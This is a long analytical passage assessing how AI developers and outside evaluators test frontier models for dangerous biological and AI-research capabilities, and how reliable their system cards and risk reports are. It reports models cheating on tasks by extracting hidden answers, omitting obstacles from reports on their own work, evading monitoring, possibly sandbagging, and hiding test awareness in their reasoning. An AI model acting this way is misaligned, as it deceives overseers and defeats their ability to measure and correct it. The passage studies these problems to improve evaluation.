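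In another new test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent methods for making predictions in biology, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the predictions and the novelty of the method separately. Accuracy is easy to check against results the model has not seen, but the novelty grade depends on the judge, so readers need to know who or what assigned it to interpret it.

OpenAI gives more detail about elicitation for Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. A model might do better with an expert correcting it, but an attacker in a poorly equipped laboratory would probably do worse, so the two conditions could bias the result in opposite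 directions. Readers who know both conditions can at least see that the result describes an unsupervised model in a very good laboratory.

OpenAI usefully admits that it has no threshold yet for the Sequitur test, so readers know not to treat the result as a pass. The falsification condition that matters most for the overall verdict is the one that separates High from Critical. Mowshowitz could reach only a tentative view on that, even though he had the scores.

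Turner chose these tests because they were new, and OpenAI labels Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and the laboratory project exploratory. The passages show how OpenAI describes new and unsettled tests, but not whether it now provides all three missing items for the established tests behind its verdicts.

The GPT-6.2 card also contains a good deal of bad news. In the overview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the models became worse at resisting jailbreaks during development, which led it to adjust their refusals. OpenAI also says that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, credits the company for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left these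 findings out, but readers still can't know whether OpenAI left out others.

### Why transparency rankings disagree

Several groups rank companies by openness, and their results can look contradictory. Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tying it for last place with the image-generation company Midjourney. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which used automated scoring to rate the documentation for 50 models, put xAI near the top with about 80%.

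The two projects measure different things. The Index covers a company's whole supply chain, including where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and what happens after people start using the model, so tests for dangerous capabilities are a small part of it. In the Atlas, safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score and critical risks another 20%.

A company's score can depend heavily on how much weight safety gets. Suppose a company answers every question about safety and only a tenth of the rest. If safety has 45% of the weight, the company scores 45 + 5.5, or 50.5%. If safety has 10%, it scores 10 + 9, or 19%. So a company that publishes a fairly full safety report and keeps nearly everything else secret can deserve a respectable rank in one table and a poor one in the other.

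The Atlas also relies on AI models to judge how complete the documentation is, but a complete document can still be uninformative. A system that checks whether a topic is present could give credit for the "sub-threshold" verdict in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card, even though the card omits the threshold that STREAM calls for.

Changes over time are also difficult to interpret. The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Companies tend to disclose little about these subjects, so the additions would have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive.

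The list of companies also changed. xAI and Midjourney were added in 2025, and without them that year's average would have been about 45, so they account for more than a quarter of the 18-point fall. Finding out how much of the rest reflects greater secrecy would require scoring the same companies on the same questions in both years. Whatever the cause, a fall in the overall average is weak evidence about dangerous-capability reporting, which could improve while companies became more secretive about their data.

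The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reed and colleagues graded reports from the same three companies, so the low STREAM grades from that spring went to the companies that were reporting the most.

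## Can a well-documented evaluation still fail to support its conclusion?

A developer could satisfy every item in STREAM and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. To turn a test score into a risk rating, its staff have to infer what the model can do, what harm people could cause with that ability, and which rating the evidence as a whole supports.

### From a score to an ability

In early 2025 Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. The model scored 0.24 and its predecessor scored 0.21, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same predecessor on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for one model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.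 But a gap this large suggests that Anthropic's tests under-elicited the model's capabilities.

The number of attempts also affects the score. In their spring 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic gave models one attempt at each AI research task. Google DeepMind did the same at first and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Such a jump is unsurprising, because a model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸).

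Which figure is more useful depends on the threat. A hacker can often try an exploit hundreds of times and see at once whether it works, so the score with many attempts better reflects the real danger. Someone trying to grow a virus, though, may lose weeks to each failure.

Scores can also be too high. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate therefore depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

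| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR explained the problem clearly, but readers still don't know the model's time horizon.

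### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes scores harder to interpret and could raise or lower them. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also look for loopholes in the grading, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tasks. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in that model, along with reasoning about the test environment.

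Developers now discuss the problem openly, as OpenAI did in its GPT-6.2 card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with stricter and looser safeguards, has sections on the model's references to being graded and on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

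Evaluators can look for signs of test awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at controlling their written reasoning, a transcript that doesn't mention a test becomes weaker evidence that the model was unaware of one.

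METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not determine whether this had happened, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

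A model can also underperform simply because it refuses some tasks. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so it took some results from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Evaluators can easily count open refusals, but they have trouble telling a half-hearted answer from an incompetent one.

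### From an ability to harm in the world

A model may have the ability that a test measures and still be of little use to an attacker. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

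Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests, because it tests practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. ProtocolQA has a different weakness. The model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could download the correct protocol, so a high score may reflect a real skill that an attacker doesn't need.

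People who doubt that chatbots could lead to biological attacks have two main objections that these tests barely address. Much laboratory skill is physical and comes only with practice, and written answers cannot show whether a novice would acquire it. An attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg partly accept both points, but reply that expert virologists do not seem to treat physical skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

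A study in which novices do real laboratory work would help, but it could also mislead. It would overstate the danger if the task were too simple or the researchers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It would understate the danger if it ended after a few weeks or the volunteers were less motivated than a terrorist.

Developers sometimes doubt their own tests. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, the DNA fragments that Mythos 5.1 designed met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even Anthropic's "low concern" level. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. Without that warning, a reader would have counted the result as evidence of safety.

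Cybersecurity tests have had similar trouble. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his firm's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from summer 2026, he says testers are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The July break-in at Hugging Face was better evidence about OpenAI's experimental models than any benchmark, but developers can't reasonably plan to rely on such incidents to learn about their models.

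### From the evidence to a verdict

The last inference, from test results to a risk rating, often gets the least explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described it as close to saturation, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it rated o3 below High, the level at which a model gives such help.

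OpenAI may have been right, because a novice needs more than good answers to make a weapon, and the tests may be much easier than making one. But a model could apparently score at expert level on all of these tests and still be rated below High, and outside critics complained that summer that OpenAI had not said what results would prove its conclusion wrong.

OpenAI's cybersecurity results had the same gap. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of these challenges without internet access. OpenAI did not state what percentage would be sufficient.

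One of Anthropic's published thresholds may have been impossible for any model to cross. In its trial of help with acquiring biological weapons, people who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%. Scores above 100% may have been possible, but Anthropic did not give the range.

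A developer can also keep using a threshold after finding that the test behind it is no longer valid. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic declared its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the relevant ability. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier judgment. A reader who saw only the second card would have taken the result as ruling out the ability.

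Anthropic also argued that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, the model for which it was adding protections. But a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison works better when the developer has already judged the stronger model to be below the threshold, as Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be for automated AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 noted that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. This was a sensible reason for less concern about AI research, although any mistake in judging the stronger model would also affect the judgment of the weaker one.

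### Why weak tests can still justify precautions

Ho and Berg agreed with much of this criticism. They found that the developers' tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, and that readers had to take many of the results on trust. Yet they concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in giving Opus 4 the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections, which add stronger security and stronger barriers to misuse.

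Both positions make sense because the two companies made different claims. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training. Ambiguous results support that statement, but they don't support OpenAI's rating of o3 as below the level of concern.

An example with invented numbers shows what we can still learn from a saturated test. Suppose 20% of new models could give a novice serious help. Of these, 99% score above the experts on a benchmark, but so do 90% of the harmless models. A high score then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21.6%. A low score would cut it to 2.4%, but strong models almost never get one.

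A figure of 21.6% does not justify announcing that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. A company could still reasonably pay for filters, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The case for waiting for stronger evidence depends on how burdensome the precautions are, including for biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block.

### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

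Once models saturated the evaluations, developers could no longer rely on the easiest argument for safety, that their models lacked dangerous abilities. By autumn 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They argued instead that their safeguards would stop people from using those abilities.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 is an example. The company's lower biological threshold, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, far above the experts' average. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1,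 so it treated the model as though it had. It also said that when it already has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

This is a reasonable use of scarce testing time, but once the protections are on, it hardly matters whether the virology score is 0.58 or 0.68. The public instead needs evidence that the filters resist determined users, cover every route to the model and stay in place after release, and that thieves cannot copy the model and run it without the filters.

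At first developers supplied this evidence unevenly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their filters and published tests of how well they held up. Google DeepMind gave almost no detail, and xAI did not explain how its filters worked or how well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) promised the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". Readers can tell from this that the safeguards had improved since the previous model, but they need test results to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

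Tests of a safety classifier can't show whether it is running in deployment. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. However well the classifiers did in testing, they could not have stopped anything in those chats. The public learned of the gap only because Anthropic found and published it.

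Developers also adjust their safeguards after release. That same month, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms and still barred work on virology and toxicology, so the change may have reduced safety little, if at all.

### What replaced the saturated tests of AI research

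The argument from safeguards is weaker for automated AI research. The people most likely to use a model to speed up AI development are the developer's own staff, and filters on the public product do not restrain them. The conclusion therefore still depends heavily on evidence about the model's ability, even though developers are running out of useful tests here too.

Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low" in the August 2026 Risk Report. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic now relies more on what it observes inside the company. According to Benzinga's summary of the report, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and AI had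 made research there significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Two observations support the verdict in the Mythos 5.1 card, published two weeks later. Anthropic did not see a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones.

Measuring the pace of research addresses the actual concern much more directly than any benchmark does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, but only Anthropic has the records of its own research, and even its staff have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. METR later examined the company's internal evidence and put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three, so nobody can say confidently that the pace has not doubled.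 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited METR's estimate when he rejected Anthropic's verdict on the model it released in November. Anthropic had also revised the threshold between its first two risk reports, which makes verdicts from different months harder to compare.

Outside testers have run into the same limit. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping that enough failures would quickly establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, so METR could not establish an upper bound and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

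METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on watching the model work. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It asked for more time, tests and information before anyone placed much confidence in the result.

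In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion, and it used similar wording for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take it for verification. A result can be consistent with a model being slightly above a threshold as well as below it. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

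METR (2026) reported that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR was uncertain about full automation but thought it unlikely. In METR's late-November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### The biological verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

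Anthropic still makes an argument from inability for its higher biological threshold, CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model does not cross it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that Anthropic offers | What an outsider can check |
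|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 had weaknesses that kept it below CB-2 | Expert ratings, comments from red-teamers and a tabletop exercise | The scoring rubric and the ratings |
| Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of these weaknesses | A comparison across the company's biological tests | The model's judgement on harmless research problems |
| A model with these weaknesses cannot replace a top specialist | Anthropic's own assessment | Whether the reasoning is plausible |

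Most of the evidence for the first step is in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic names four weaknesses in the model: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (a poor sense of how reliable its own technical claims are), and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Its red-teamers found examples of these weaknesses. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. The model also kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

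Experts also rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

The absence of a 4 is the closest thing here to a rule-out result, since the top of the scale nearly matches the wording of the threshold, but it comes from very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary on the Mythos 5.1 card, estimates that there may have been fewer than ten experts. If none of three randomly chosen chemists gives a 4, the share of all such chemists who would give one could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten experts, the limit is 26%. The disagreement among the chemists also suggests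 that the score depends heavily on who asks the questions.

The tabletop exercise partly counts against the verdict. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Specialists in plant disease did only slightly better than general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. The result shows the model making up for missing expertise, which is what the threshold is about. It does not show that the model had crossed CB-2, because the specialists were not among the few best in the world.

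Elicitation is another problem. The red-teamers generally used an early helpful-only version, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in it. If so, part of the evidence for the verdict reflects that version more than the model. The outside commentary raises a similar doubt about an automated RNA sequence design task, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

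The second step compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the two differed only modestly across its biological tests and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses. It may have improved on others, so the argument depends on whether the weaknesses that persist are enough on their own to disqualify a model. Outside scientists could safely test part of this. Opus 5.5 is sold publicly, so a chemist could ask it to plan a harmless project and count the figures it invents.

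The third step is the hardest to assess. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could probably hire competent scientists. If an ordinary specialist can catch the errors, then the errors slow the team down without forcing it to recruit one of the world's best. Anthropic's conclusion follows if only a world-leading specialist can catch them. Anthropic writes that catching them takes "significant expertise", which could describe either kind of specialist.

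The outside commentary nonetheless agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its biological evidence, although the company had sought one for automated AI research. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which makes a mistake about the threshold less dangerous while those safeguards hold.

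In November Anthropic again said that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. The model's card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" like those of earlier models. But graders estimated that the plans in a new tabletop exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict but asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change it. Anthropic described the differences between Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as modest, and he calls the step to Mythos 5.2 modest too. A series of modest steps can cross a threshold even if no single step looks large enough to do so, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect the crossing in advance.

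## What has outside review of the reports found and changed?

Mowshowitz formed his doubts about Mythos 5.2 by reading its public card. A few outside organisations have had more access. Some have compared a developer's argument with internal documents, and others have tested a model before its release. Supporters of disclosure say it lets outsiders check a developer's work, but what outsiders can discover depends on which kind of access they have.

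### Reading, reviewing and retesting

A careful reader of public documents can find gaps in the reasoning and inconsistent numbers, which is how Ho and Berg noticed Anthropic's apparent threshold of 125%. But readers have to assume that the published account of a test matches what happened. To check that, a reviewer needs the original questions and results, or answers from the staff who ran the test. New tests produce evidence that the developer did not select, although the developer still chooses which version of the model the testers get and for how long.

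According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public products and public information, which rarely reveals a test's exact conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders who get more access usually negotiate individual contracts whose terms are seldom public, and the developer can strongly influence what they assess, when they assess it and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors.

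### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands that field best, and it concluded that the risk from automated research was very low in every field.

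Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the evidence for the first step came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model as an agent) could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

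Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. It wrote that it had gone back to the five, and that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, while the other 15 people had answered no. Anthropic believed that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR considered the published sentence inaccurate.

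The survey's answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so the survey would have produced a unanimous no even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR graded each of its objections by how much doubt it cast on Anthropic's claims.

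| Objection | METR's grade | Could a reader of the public documents have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "<50%" | Significant | No, Anthropic shared the questions privately |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | No, METR learned of it in correspondence |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged a no | Minor | No |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor | No |
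| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Yes, from the system card |
| AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as an early proxy | Significant | Yes |

METR objected to the wording of a survey that told employees it was a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", the next level of Anthropic's safety protections, and that put the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also thought that 16 responses were too few, and its earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

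METR found that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes.

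Much of this outside evidence appeared only after the model's release. Months of uneventful public use are a good reason to believe in May that a model released in February was safe, but that evidence wasn't available when the release decision was made. If Anthropic had surveyed its staff in the same way about a more dangerous model, the survey might well have produced the same reassuring sentence.

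METR gave none of the objections its most serious grade, "critical", which it uses for problems that make it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have called some of these issues critical without evidence from outside the report. METR was also unsure whether a model's inability to automate research fully is enough to consider the risk low. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

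### What Anthropic agreed to correct

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two final versions on 27 April. One version assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct it by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest". METR published both while still waiting for the public report to change. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed the original and a revised version of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the revision.

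The two corrections to the February report would make its description of the survey more accurate, but they would not fix the survey itself or change the conclusion. METR more broadly advised using a larger sample and more neutral questions, and tracking earlier signs of progress such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. By August, Anthropic was relying more on measurements of how fast its research was progressing. That fits METR's advice, but Anthropic also needed to replace its saturated tests, so it might have made the change anyway.

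The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR finished it, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the argument nor the review applied.

### The November review

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered models up to 15 July. METR received a private version and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

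The threshold concerns the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in Anthropic's July policy. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

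The estimate was 1.97, but the public report said only that it was below two, which gives little idea of how close the decision was. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true acceleration was above two would be about 46%, or somewhat less given Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high. A reader of the report might reasonably have guessed 10%. Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by publishing its estimate with a margin of error, as STREAM asks developers to do for benchmark scores.

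This correction also came late. METR published its review almost twelve weeks after the Risk Report, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. That same week, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted material, believes Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic's wording, but Anthropic's own figures were reason enough to write the same thing.

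METR wrote the review alongside its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and published its own report. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology, but the model still had its refusal training. SecureBio gave the later version four sets of questions.

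| Test | What it covers | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory work with viruses | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on especially dangerous human viruses | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

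The model outscored every expert who took the first three tests. On World Class Bio it outscored all but one, who had answered only two questions. These comparisons are less exact than they look because experts often answer only some of the questions, but they would still make it hard to argue that the model lacked expert knowledge.

SecureBio's most useful finding was that the model could refuse a task and still help with it. In the DNA-screening task, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In a set of tasks about designing proteins with specialised AI tools, it sometimes declined the dangerous request, suggested a safer alternative and then supplied information that also solved the original problem. On one of these tasks, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. A developer that counted all these runs as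 refusals would overstate how well the model was protected.

Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. The model tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details, which SecureBio thought would probably limit its help to novices more than to experienced scientists. When one biologist asked for a research plan, the model proposed experiments much like those in a follow-up study that had not yet been published. A harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened its refusals. SecureBio was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a determined user because it did not systematically try to jailbreak the model.

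The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability at them. A version without refusal training would have helped, and SecureBio had one when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Those later tests also led OpenAI to update the model's refusals in the DNA-screening task, which was the clearest change to a model that any of these outside assessments produced.

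SecureBio says it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep others from taking its findings out of context. Publishing separately also lets it control how readers first encounter its results. By contrast, readers of Anthropic's cards had to find METR's own summaries to learn how limited METR's tests had been.

### Who pays, who edits and how long access lasts

Evaluators have tried to set common rules for their independence. SecureBio helped write the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, and describes how it meets each part. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safeguards, chooses its own methods, controls its own analysis and writing, and discloses its funding. A developer may ask it to redact confidential business information but may not use redactions to conceal unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its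 conclusions.

The terms of METR's reviews have varied widely, even with one company in one year. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report.

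| Work | What the reviewers had | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on automated research, May | The public report and a private supplement | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information from Anthropic; ten business days with the model | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions but prompted minor changes |
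| METR on automated research, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

A right to veto or edit the evaluator's writing gives the developer too much control under AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it. METR at least disclosed these rights, so readers could take them into account.

A veto can mislead readers even if the company never uses it. If a company can block unfavourable reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones. This is less worrying in the May case because Anthropic allowed METR to state publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. METR also published an unfavourable finding.

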